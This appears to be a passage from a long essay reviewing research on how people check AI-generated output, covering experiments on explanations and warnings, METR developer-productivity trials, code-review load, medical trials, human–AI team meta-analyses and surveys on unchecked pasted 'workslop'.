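Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations create false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Their figures don't quite support this. False trust was highest, at 47 percent, among people who saw no explanation. It was 42 percent among those who saw the model's full reasoning, who accepted many more right answers than the first group and about the same number of wrong ones. People's ratings of the reasoning are better evidence that it persuaded them. When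 they rated it helpful, they accepted 87 percent of the answers and judged 56 percent correctly. When they rated it unhelpful, they accepted 36 percent and judged 67 percent correctly. So a checker's feeling that an explanation helped is not a reliable sign that the answer is right.

### Warnings, highlighting and confidence signals

Telling people when to be careful would be simpler. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three ways of doing this with 400 people, who answered two logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. Everyone answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, then answered again. One group's advice ended with a reminder to verify it. Another group's advice had uncertain words highlighted in red or pink. A third group got the argument without the final answer and had to work that out themselves.

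The table gives the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

| Change to the advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

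All three changes reduced over-reliance, but only the reminder significantly improved appropriate reliance, and it didn't do so for the jars. The researchers measured appropriate reliance as the acceptance rate for right advice divided by the rate for wrong advice. The study made 12 such comparisons, so one significant improvement could be due to chance. Blanchard and colleagues also list a randomised trial in which, according to its title, "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail. A reminder is easy to add, but people will probably stop noticing it if the same one appears under every answer.

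Highlighting mostly made people more suspicious. Taken at face value, the table implies that when the model is wrong 5 percent of the time, highlighting is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does about 15 times as much harm as a right one does good. Leaving out the final answer had a similar problem with the jars. On the broadest measure of reliance, it raised the share of bad advice that people ignored from 15 to 43 percent, but cut the share of good advice they used from 91 to 67 percent. People also took much longer.

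People couldn't tell when they had made a mistake. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one. Feeling sure is therefore not a good enough reason for a checker to stop checking.

Part of the trouble with Bo and colleagues' highlighting is that it marked words to which the model had given a low probability. A word can get a low probability because several synonyms would fit equally well, even if the sentence is true. Leaving a false claim unmarked is a worse error. *SpanUQ* (2026) points out that measures based on whether a model repeats itself give their lowest uncertainty to confident hallucinations, because the model makes the same false claim every time. Readers may also assume that someone has checked the text that isn't highlighted.

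In an experiment reported in *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked answers to arithmetic and reading questions. Highlighting the facts that supported an answer cut their checking time by nearly 25 percent but made them more likely to accept the answer. With highlighting, they correctly judged 84 percent of right answers but only 55 percent of wrong ones.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* reports a more encouraging result from a field experiment at the consulting firm Accenture. Business research professionals there used a tool that highlighted possible errors and omissions in generated text. Their accuracy improved, and the work didn't take significantly longer. Marking omissions is especially useful because readers otherwise have nothing on the page to prompt them to look for what is missing. But the rise in accuracy doesn't show whether the professionals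 also threw out more correct text. They were also doing their usual kind of work, so they were probably better able to act on a highlight than strangers solving logic puzzles.

Telling people how confident the model is can backfire if the confidence is unreliable. In the fact-checking experiment, people used 63 percent of the verdicts that came with a certainty above 50 percent and 47 percent of the others, even though the researchers had arranged the claims so that certainty was unrelated to accuracy. Hedged wording has the same weakness. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that first-person expressions of uncertainty make people rely less on an answer, but that helps only if the model hedges more when it is wrong. Zhu and colleagues found that making a model's least confident explanations sound unsure didn't reliably help raters.

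In the 2026 trial with 72 physicians, some doctors saw two such signals beside the advice from ChatGPT-5.1, a reminder about its accuracy and a confidence signal for each case. A general reminder can make a doctor more careful, but it doesn't point to the cases where the advice is wrong. The confidence signal can do that if it tends to be lower for wrong advice, as in the earlier example of a pilot. Because these doctors saw both signals, comparing them with doctors who saw neither can't separate the two effects.

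### A procedure for one reviewer

A reviewer can combine the more promising remedies without special software, for example when checking a generated summary of a 40-page lease. The evidence for each remedy comes from a different experiment, so their combined effect is uncertain. Using all of them is also too slow for text that is safe to trust or not worth checking.

1. **Write down what the summary should contain.** Before reading it, she lists the points that matter, such as the rent, the notice period and who pays for repairs. If she already has a view about any of them, she writes that down too, with how sure she is. The list helps her notice omissions.

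2. **Decide which mistakes would be serious.** A wrong notice period could cost a year's rent, while a misspelt street name may not matter. For each serious point, she decides what would settle it, which here means the wording of the clause. She also sets a time limit. It is easier to do this before a polished summary has persuaded her that everything is fine.

3. **Ask for the summary in a new conversation, without giving her own view.** She asks for a page number and a short quotation for every point. This makes checking easier than rereading the whole lease. If the model is going to give reasons as well, she reads them last.

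4. **Compare the summary with her list.** She marks anything missing, anything that differs from what she expected, and any two statements that can't both be true. Numbers deserve a quick calculation, since people usually accepted Theta's wrong answers even when the explanations contradicted themselves.

5. **Open the lease at every serious point, including those where the summary agrees with her.** She copies the relevant words or figure next to the claim before deciding whether they match. Simply opening the page isn't enough, because people can look straight at contrary evidence without taking it in. She then checks the other disagreements, any points the model seemed unsure about, and a few random points that nothing has marked as doubtful.

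6. **Look for new evidence when a doubt remains.** Going back to the model's answer provides none, though people who let many errors through in the study by Liu and colleagues did so repeatedly. A related clause or a colleague who knows the building would be more useful. If nothing of that kind is available, she can ask for the best arguments for and against the claim and treat both as leads to check.

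7. **Record the decision.** For each point, she notes her first view, the model's answer, what she opened, what she decided and how long it took. If the truth comes out later, she adds that.

She can use the record to apply the same test to her own habits. She needs to know what share of the right claims and what share of the wrong claims she accepted. She won't learn either by looking only at mistakes that caused trouble, because nobody complains about a correct sentence she deleted. So she should occasionally pick a few accepted claims and a few rejected ones at random and have someone else check them thoroughly.

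Small changes in these figures mean little. If she accepted 10 of 40 wrong claims before adding a step and 6 of 40 afterwards, the improvement could easily be due to chance. But if the step takes an hour a day and hasn't changed any of her decisions in a month, she has good reason to drop it and spend the hour opening more sources.

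## Measuring whether checked output was a net gain

A reviewer's record of her decisions shows how many errors she caught and how long the checking took. It can't show whether using the model was worthwhile, because she doesn't know how long the same work would have taken without the model or how good the result would have been.

To find out, someone has to compare finished work done both ways. Let T be the total hours a task takes, including writing prompts, reviewing the output and redoing whatever fails. Let Q be the quality of the final result, expressed in the hours of work it is worth, and let R be the hours of later repairs. If the subscript 1 means with the model and 0 means without it, the net gain per task is

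$$(Q_1 - Q_0) + (T_0 - T_1) - (R_1 - R_0)$$

Suppose an analyst writes a report in six hours unaided. With a model, she spends one hour on prompts, two on review and one on rework, and her readers like the result just as much. She has saved two hours. But suppose one in ten of the reports she makes with the model contains an error that takes ten hours to fix, compared with one in 40 of her unaided reports. Repairs then add an average of an hour per report with the model and a quarter of an hour without it, so the gain falls to 1.25 hours. If each repair takes 30 hours, she loses a quarter of an hour per report by using the model.

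Comparing people's AI-assisted tasks with their other tasks is misleading, because people tend to give a model the tasks it does well, and they also use it for extra work they would otherwise have skipped. The best remedy is to list the tasks first and then randomly choose which ones people may use AI for. A randomised trial like this measures the total time directly, whereas GDPval calculated savings with a formula.

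### Programmers who thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial, which METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, ran in the first half of 2025. The 16 programmers who took part had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI. They reported all the time they spent, including time on changes that code reviewers requested. The projects had high standards, so the finished work should have been about equally good with or without AI.

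Tasks took 19 percent longer when the programmers could use AI (confidence interval, 2 to 39 percent). The programmers had expected AI to cut the time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20 percent. At these rates, a task that took two hours without AI would take about 2 hours 23 minutes with it, but the programmers would believe it had taken 1 hour 36 minutes. Economists had predicted that AI would cut the time by 39 percent, and machine-learning experts had predicted 38 percent.

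The 19 percent figure is now out of date. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor, which fewer than half of them had tried before. They also knew their projects very well, so a model was probably less useful to them than it would be to a newcomer.

In August 2025, METR began a follow-up covering more than 800 tasks and 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part before. METR (2026) reports that the returning programmers took 18 percent less time with AI (from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and the new ones took 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both ranges include zero, so either saving could be due to chance.

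The true savings were probably larger, because the trial missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some programmers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

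A few missing tasks like that can greatly change the measured saving. Suppose a programmer has nine two-hour tasks that AI shortens by 4 percent, and one 20-hour task that AI shortens to two hours. If he submits only the nine, the trial finds a saving of 4 percent. Over all ten tasks, AI cuts his time from 38 hours to about 19, a saving of 49 percent. METR thinks only a minority of programmers and tasks were missing, which limits the bias, but it still considers the data very weak evidence of how much the savings have grown.

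Some participants in the follow-up also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an AI agent ran. Others said that the quality of their code, or the number of tests they wrote, depended on whether they had AI, and a comparison of times doesn't measure that.

Programmers seem to have some idea of where AI will help. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

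METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids most of these problems, because everyone did the same task and nobody had to work without AI. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a model-training script, and were randomly assigned to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. On this task, people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Without an unaided group, the pilot can't show how much time either model saved compared with working by hand. A script's running time is also very easy to check, unlike most of what people ask models to write.

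### Why people misjudge their own savings

The programmers in the 2025 trial did about 15 tasks each, roughly half of them with AI, and were still wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. People outside a trial have even less evidence, because they have to imagine how long the work would have taken without AI.

Self-reported speedups may also differ from the increase in the value of people's work, which is what matters. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The answers can differ because AI makes it quick to do things that matter little. For example, a researcher might use AI to quickly build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand. That feels like an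 enormous saving, but without AI the researcher would sensibly not have built the dashboard at all.

Some of the value estimates were probably too high as well. Seven people gave answers of ten times or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. They knew about the 2025 trial, so they may have been more realistic or may have overcorrected.

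Activity logs record how long work took, so nobody has to remember it, but someone or something must still estimate how long it would have taken without the model. In a separate study, METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the work that succeeded. Dividing that estimate by the time the staff spent gave savings factors from about 1.5 to 13.

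METR treats these factors as rough upper limits. For one staff member, about 47 percent of the estimated hours in a sample were for work they wouldn't have done without AI. The factors also cover only the tasks people chose to give to the agent. Someone who works four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings gets only 2.5 times as much done overall. When staff estimated their own savings for a few days, every estimate was lower than the one from the logs, so a model can overestimate the time saved even more than people do.

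The reported gains may still be real. The 40-point gap between belief and measurement in 2025 came from 16 people using older tools, so we can't simply subtract it from the gains reported in a 2026 survey. Programmers who turn down paid work because they would have to do it without AI evidently value AI highly, though perhaps partly because it makes the work more pleasant.

A person could run the same kind of trial on their own work by listing tasks, forecasting how long each will take, and tossing a coin to decide whether to use the model for it. The trial would need more tasks than most people expect. Suppose tasks typically take between 60 and 165 percent of the forecast time. With 20 tasks, ten done with the model and ten without, chance alone could easily produce an apparent time saving of a third. With 200 tasks, chance would rarely produce an apparent saving of more than about 13 percent.

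### More code, less review

Gains from AI tend to shrink as studies get closer to ordinary work. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies of programmers' productivity published between 2022 and 2025. The overall effect was 0.33 standard deviations (Hedges' g), which would put the average programmer with AI ahead of about 63 percent of programmers without it. The effect was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and the last two could be due to chance. Studies with a lower risk of bias also found smaller effects, 0.08 compared with 0.50, although that difference wasn't statistically significant.

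A similar decline appears within a single study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which measured output at successive stages. The researchers used data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and matched those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. In the table, a commit is a saved set of related changes, a pull request is a proposal to add changes to a shared project, and a release is a packaged version for users.

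| Output per developer | Multiple after adopting all the AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

An employer would see a gain of 180 percent by counting commits but 30 percent by counting releases. Even counting releases doesn't establish whether anyone benefits. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four large marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which can be valuable too.

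Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. The two are poor substitutes for each other, with an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25. For a single stage that gives both inputs equal weight, the formula would be

$$Y = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right]^{-1/3}$$

X is the code from the previous stage, H is the human effort spent reviewing and finishing it, and both start at 1. If X rises to 2.8 while H stays the same, output rises by only 24 percent, and even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26 percent. If X rises to 2.8 and H rises by half, output rises by 80 percent. So when a model already produces more than people can review, extra review time raises output far more than a faster model does.

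*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a company that didn't expand its reviewing enough. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

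It is less certain how much of this was due to AI, because developers chose when to start using it. The main estimate from He and colleagues is that AI had raised each developer's output by 46 percent by April 2026, after allowing for changes that affected the whole company. Other methods gave average effects as small as 14 percent, though they probably miss part of a gain that grows with use.

The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Approvals without a comment stayed at about half of all pull requests, so each reviewer gave about twice as many. Automated reviewers covered 84 percent of pull requests by the end, up from about 19 percent.

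Multiplying these shares by the output figures gives approximate monthly counts. People commented on about eight of each developer's pull requests a month before the increase and about nine after it, while the number that no person reviewed rose from roughly two to 14. Some of those may have been safe to trust, and an automated reviewer probably looked at most of them. But a company that counts only pull requests would record the whole increase as a gain and miss that people were checking a much smaller share of the code.

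To check whether more bad code got through, He and colleagues looked at reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

An unchanged revert rate is weak evidence that quality held up, because a team can revert only the errors it notices. Suppose 2 percent of changes are faulty and the team notices and reverts half of them, so the revert rate is 1 percent. If the share of faulty changes then doubles to 4 percent, and the team reads less and notices only a quarter of them, the revert rate is still 1 percent, but the share of changes that are faulty and remain in the code has tripled from 1 percent to 3 percent. Teams also often fix a fault with a new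 change instead of reverting the old one, and they don't revert code that works but is hard to modify later.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites a case study in which a physicist supervising a coding agent found that one of its calculations was physically invalid, even though the code had passed its numerical tests. A less attentive supervisor would have kept the calculation, and the revert rate would have stayed at zero.

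Evidence on later repairs is mixed. *The Customer Is the Builder* also cites a 2026 study by He and others, in which developers worked faster at first but the code became lastingly more complex. Complex code usually takes longer to change, so some of the time saved early may be lost later. However, He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which developers had no more trouble extending code that others had written with AI than code written without it. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found that leading open-source AI projects now produce more code with fewer human review comments per line. The drop in comments could equally mean that the code has improved or that reviewers have stopped reading it closely.

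A large increase in code can accompany a large gain in real productivity. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

### Patients and doctors

In medicine, researchers can compare people's answers with experts' answers instead of relying on counts of output. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) describes a trial in which 1,298 members of the public read medical scenarios, then had to identify a possible condition and decide what to do about it. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the others used any source they liked.

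When given the scenarios directly, the models identified relevant conditions 94.9 percent of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3 percent of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5 percent and less than 44.2 percent of the time, respectively. On both measures, they did no better than people without the models.

Someone who tested only the models would have predicted a large benefit, but the measured benefit was about zero. The researchers attribute this to the interaction between users and models. They also found that neither standard tests of medical knowledge nor simulated patients predicted these failures. The models tested are old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details or stating their advice clearly. A higher score on a medical exam wouldn't show that, so researchers need to test newer models with real users.

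Doctors did gain from a model of the same generation. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* reports a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage five cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources. They averaged 43.0 out of 100, compared with 35.7 for the others, and the adjusted difference was 6.5 points (95 percent confidence interval, 2.7 to 10.2). Any errors in the advice came from GPT-4 itself, unlike in the trials where researchers planted them.

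The doctors with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case than the others, who took 11 or 12 minutes. The extra time explains little of the improvement in their answers, which was still 5.4 points after the researchers adjusted for time. Whether that improvement was worth two minutes depends on how much a busy doctor could have done for another patient in that time.

The scoring may have made the model look more helpful than it was. Graders gave credit for correct answers but took nothing off for wrong ones, so a doctor could score higher just by writing more. After the researchers adjusted for answer length, the gain was 3.7 points. They also rated 4.2 percent of the responses written with GPT-4 as having a high likelihood of harm, compared with 2.9 percent of the others. The shares rated as potentially causing severe harm were almost the same, at 7.7 and 7.5 percent.

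GPT-4 alone scored 43.7, about the same as the doctors who used it. The trial is therefore evidence that doctors should consult the model on cases like these, but not that a doctor improves on the model's answers. GPT-4 alone made only 25 attempts, so the true difference between the two could be several points in either direction.

### When a person and a model beat the better of the two

A person using a model can do better than the person alone but worse than the model alone. Suppose a person answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and a model answers 80 correctly. Both are right on 60, only the person on 10, only the model on 20, and neither on the other 10. If the person always knew which answer to use, she would score 90. If she chose at random whenever the two answers differed, she would score about 75, which is better than working alone but worse than copying the model. To beat the model,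 she has to correct more errors than she introduces.

The largest collection of evidence on this comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, who published a first analysis in 2024 and a much bigger one in October 2026. The first covered 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The second, in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, all with generative AI, and shows much the same pattern. The effect compared with people alone is 0.53, which would put the average person with AI ahead of about 70 percent of people without it. The effect compared with the better of the person and the AI is −0.35, based on the 171 results where the experimenters had also tested the AI by itself.

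Whether combining a person with AI helps depends heavily on which of them is better at the task. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the 2024 analysis found that the combination did better than the person alone when the person was stronger (g = 0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). A likely reason is that people who know more than the model are also better at telling when it is wrong. *Confirmation bias* (2025) recounts that the combination also did worse than the better of the two on decision tasks, but better on content creation tasks. Someone editing a draft can keep the good parts and rewrite the rest, which usually isn't possible when choosing between two diagnoses.

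People who are worse at a task than the model should therefore usually consult it, but they shouldn't expect their corrections to improve its answers. In the 2026 analysis, people gained most from AI when it was better than they were. In the same situation, the earlier analysis found that people working with AI fell furthest behind the AI alone.

These averages are a poor guide to any single workplace, because results varied enormously between experiments and the ones that tested the AI alone may not be typical. In 2024, the researchers found no overall loss or gain against the better of the person alone and the AI alone in studies from 2022 and 2023. The comparison is also slightly biased against the combination, because the researchers decide which of the two was better after seeing the scores, so a lucky score can set the standard. AI agents searched for the 2026 papers and extracted the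 numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each step.

An average score also gives every error the same weight, so a reviewer who lowers the score slightly may still be worth having if she catches the rare disastrous error. And using the AI alone isn't always an option, since a lawyer has to check a filing however well the model writes it.

Dividing a task between people and AI may help more than asking people to check everything. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, including when compared with whichever of the two did better alone. For example, a doctor might examine the patient and discuss their wishes while the model lists diagnoses to consider. The finding is a correlation across experiments that differed in many other ways, so it still needs a direct test.

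Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This is compatible with the experiment with Theta, in which explanations led people to accept more right answers and more wrong ones.

Feedback might help people get better at telling the two apart. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyses the 74 studies behind the 2024 results. Most of them never told participants whether their answers were right. In studies that gave both explanations and feedback, people working with AI tended to do better than either the people or the AI alone. In studies that gave explanations without feedback, they tended to do worse than the better of the two. The evidence is tentative, but most of these experiments may have underestimated what people can learn to do with a model they use every day if they find out when it was wrong.

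## When copying generated text adds nothing

So far, the person using the model has mostly been the one who wanted the answer. But people also paste answers into emails, chats and reports for others to read. Suppose a manager asks in a group chat whether the company needs a permit to hang a sign outside its shop. A colleague puts the question to a chatbot and pastes the 400-word reply without reading it. The argument that he has given her nothing goes like this:

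1. She has access to the same model.
2. She could have asked it the same question and received much the same answer.
3. He checked nothing and changed nothing.
4. The pasted text therefore gives her only what she could have had in a minute.
5. She can't safely act on it until someone checks it, and he has left all of that work to her.

People who receive copied AI text often object that they could have asked the AI themselves. One Microsoft employee surveyed for *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) asked colleagues to "assume I've already asked the AI". Alpert (2026) makes the same objection to long documents generated from a short prompt, since their readers can talk to ChatGPT directly.

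The manager may even be worse off than if nobody had replied. She doesn't know what her colleague typed or which model he used, and his name on the message may make her trust it more than she would trust a chatbot. If she knows the subject better than he does, she has to correct the reply before others in the chat act on it. *claude no* (Rupert, 2026) describes this as burdening experts with quality assurance on the model's responses.

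This is true even if the answer is correct. A correct answer about the permit could be worth a lot to her, but she could have got it without him. At most, he has saved her a minute and given her a second sample. If she asks the model herself and gets a different answer, she learns that it is unreliable on this question, as in the example of Kalai's three birthdays, but she could learn that just as easily by asking it twice.

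### When the recipient could not have got the same text

The argument is valid, but its premises are often false. People can't ask about things that haven't occurred to them. If the colleague had asked whether the sign's lighting would breach the lease, he might have raised a problem the manager had never considered. His contribution would then be the question, which he could have sent in one line. Hidde, in *The human input is more interesting*, quotes the computer scientist Clayton Ramsey, who would rather read the prompt because the output has less substance. Sending only the prompt works well when the model answers in seconds, but less well when an agent has worked for three hours at a cost of $50, because the recipient would have to pay for the run again.

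The sender may also have given the model information that the recipient lacks, such as notes from a meeting she missed. The output can then be new to her even if the model adds nothing to its data. Stop Sloppypasta, a website about pasted answers, suggests testing for this by asking whether the response would have been the same regardless of who asked or the context.

Text based on private information is also harder for the recipient to check. A manager who wasn't at the meeting can't tell whether the summary is right unless she gets the notes too. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) gives the example of patients who send their doctors long generated reports that diagnose them from fitness-tracker data. The readings may be useful because the doctor didn't have them before, but the diagnosis has no real medical basis, so the patient would do better to send the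 readings instead.

Choosing among drafts can add value too. Suppose a model produces a usable draft 60 percent of the time, independently on each try. With five drafts, a sender who can recognise a usable one will have one to send about 99 percent of the time. A sender who picks at random still sends a usable one only 60 percent of the time, and picking the most polished draft may be no better. Fourie observes that writing technologies have made candidate text much easier to produce, but have done much less to make it easier to judge. The choice also conveys limited information about what the sender knows. Choosing one of eight drafts conveys at most three bits, enough to answer three yes-or-no questions.

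Finally, some recipients have no access to a good model or don't know how to get a good answer from one. In the trial with 1,298 members of the public, people using the models did far worse than the models on their own when given the full scenarios. A nurse who knows which symptoms to mention could help a relative by questioning the chatbot on their behalf, even if the relative has the same chatbot on their phone.

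### Checking, correcting and answering for the text

A sender who checks the text adds something the recipient couldn't have got from the model. If 80 percent of a model's claims are right and the sender deletes three quarters of the wrong ones, 94 percent of the remaining claims are right. The shop owner in the tax example can trust claims when more than 90 percent of them are right, so she could claim these deductions without paying her accountant.

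But she has to know that the sender checked. If half the people who say "I checked this" haven't, only about 86 percent of the claims they send her are right, and she should have them checked after all. A detailed memo used to be some evidence that the sender had checked, because it took effort to write. In *Undermining Mental Proof*, Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024) use "mental proof" to mean an observable action that certifies something unobservable, such as what a person knows. They argue that AI weakens such proofs by making the actions easy. In *It's rude to show AI output to people*, the programmer Alex Martsinovich calls what readers have lost "proof-of-thought".

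Copied text can still have some added value if the sender is accountable for it. The essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues that people who assert something should stake some of their reputation on it, so that others can track how often they are right, and should be open to follow-up questions. A sender who will lose credibility over an error, and may have to pay for it, has a reason to look for it. Fahn and Li recount that Deloitte Australia agreed in October 2025 to refund the government part of the cost of a 237-page report that contained apparent AI-generated errors, including citations to papers that don't exist. Officials would have had no consultant to ask for a refund if they had pasted those citations from a chatbot themselves.

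Some writers think that even a careful sender shouldn't pass on generated prose. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues that anyone who has investigated a subject thoroughly can write something better without a model. *Why you should almost never use AI to write anything* adds that the errors are hard to notice, even for someone who gave the model detailed notes and edited the result. Alpert points out that a project plan or an incident review is often meant to make its author think. These are good reasons to write an essay or a plan by hand, but they are weaker for a routine summary or for someone writing in a second language, and a pilot can measure how many errors survive editing. Gwern's *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy* is more moderate. It says a person must improve generated text before posting it, unless they are presenting it as a sample of what a model writes.

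### One check or ten

Suppose someone spends five minutes generating a market summary and sends it to ten colleagues, each of whom needs 20 minutes to check it. She could instead check it herself in 20 minutes and spend another five writing a note of what she checked. If her colleagues trust the note, each spends two minutes reading it and looking up one point.

| What the sender does | Sender's time | Readers' time | Total |
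|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the summary unchecked | 5 min | 200 min | 205 min |
| Checks it but doesn't say so | 25 min | 200 min | 225 min |
| Checks it and says what she checked | 30 min | 20 min | 50 min |

She saves 25 minutes by skipping the check and the note, but her colleagues lose 180 minutes. Checking without saying so is worst for the group, because everyone else repeats her check.

Glyph (2026), in *Adversarial Communication*, calls the wrongness of AI output a "generalized externality", meaning a burden that falls on people other than the one who causes it. Glyph also thinks that for someone who had to do all the checking, it would usually be cheaper to have people do the work. Judging by the GDPval figures for GPT-5.5, many tasks seem to be exceptions, but a sender who skips the check still shifts the burden to her readers.

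If the sender spends 25 minutes checking the text, each reader saves 18, so checking before sending saves time overall once there are two readers. With only one reader, it is quicker for the reader to check, and the two could sensibly agree to that. It is also quicker to leave the checking to the readers if they are experts who can do in five minutes what would take the sender an hour. In that case, one expert should check the text and tell the rest.

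Ten separate checks do have one advantage. If each reader has an independent 70 percent chance of catching an error, three of them miss it on average, but almost certainly at least one catches it and can warn the others. If only the sender checks, with the same 70 percent chance, the error has a 30 percent chance of reaching all ten. This difference matters most for serious errors, and it is a reason for readers to report what they find. Many readers won't check, though. They each spend five minutes on the summary, but they may all come away with the same mistake.

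### What surveys of office workers report

The best-known figures come from BetterUp, a coaching company, and the Stanford Social Media Lab, which use the word "workslop" for generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to advance a task. In September 2025 they surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers online, and 40 percent said they had received some in the past month. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* puts the time lost at 1 hour 56 minutes per incident. According to Fortune (2025), just under half of the workslop passed between colleagues at the same level, while 18 percent of respondents had received it from people who report to them and 16 percent from managers.

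In the project's preprint, *Workslop*, 52.7 percent of the 962 workers analysed said they had sent workslop themselves. One in ten said that at least half of the AI-generated material they sent was low quality or unhelpful, according to Business Report's *The rise of 'workslop'*. Sending workslop was more common among people who trusted AI highly, had little control over their use of it, or worked for organisations that encouraged it. Fahn and Li suggest that this happens because employers reward documents they can see, and careful checking is mostly invisible.

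BetterUp has a commercial interest in these results. Its *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* ends by promoting the company's platform, and The Guardian notes that Jeffrey Hancock, who directs the Stanford lab, is a scientific adviser to BetterUp. The respondents also decided for themselves what counted as workslop and estimated the time from memory. Axios adds that employees were producing poor memos and slides long before AI.

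The cost estimate needs the most caution. BetterUp calculated a loss of $186 a month per affected employee from reported times and salaries, or about $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. But in AB Magazine's *Stop the workslop*, Alex Liebscher, one of the researchers, says the nearly two hours spent on each incident is only about 20 minutes more than it would have been if the sender hadn't used AI. By that figure, AI accounts for about a sixth of the loss, or roughly $32 a month per affected employee and $1.5 million a year for the company. If AI saved the sender more than 20 minutes, the company gained time overall, although the recipient lost some. The full two hours counts as a loss from AI only if the sender would otherwise have sent nothing. The 20-minute figure also rests on people's guesses about what would have happened without AI, and the METR trial showed that such guesses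 can be very wrong.

Choudhuri and colleagues asked Microsoft employees an open-ended question about good and bad practice when a coworker uses AI on work that reaches them. Of the roughly 990 people whose answers they analysed, 64 percent said that senders should read and verify the work first, and 19 percent complained of senders who left the checking, cutting or redoing to the reader. These figures count only people who mentioned each point, so more may agree with it, and all of them work for one technology company. Microsoft sells AI tools and employs most of the researchers, so it has little reason to exaggerate the problem, whereas BetterUp has some. The problem is more likely to be real because both surveys found it, but neither timed anyone at work. Southern (2026), in *Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers*, reports that Shopify's Tobi Lütke has also warned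 about unreviewed output being passed to colleagues.

### When many people copy the same model

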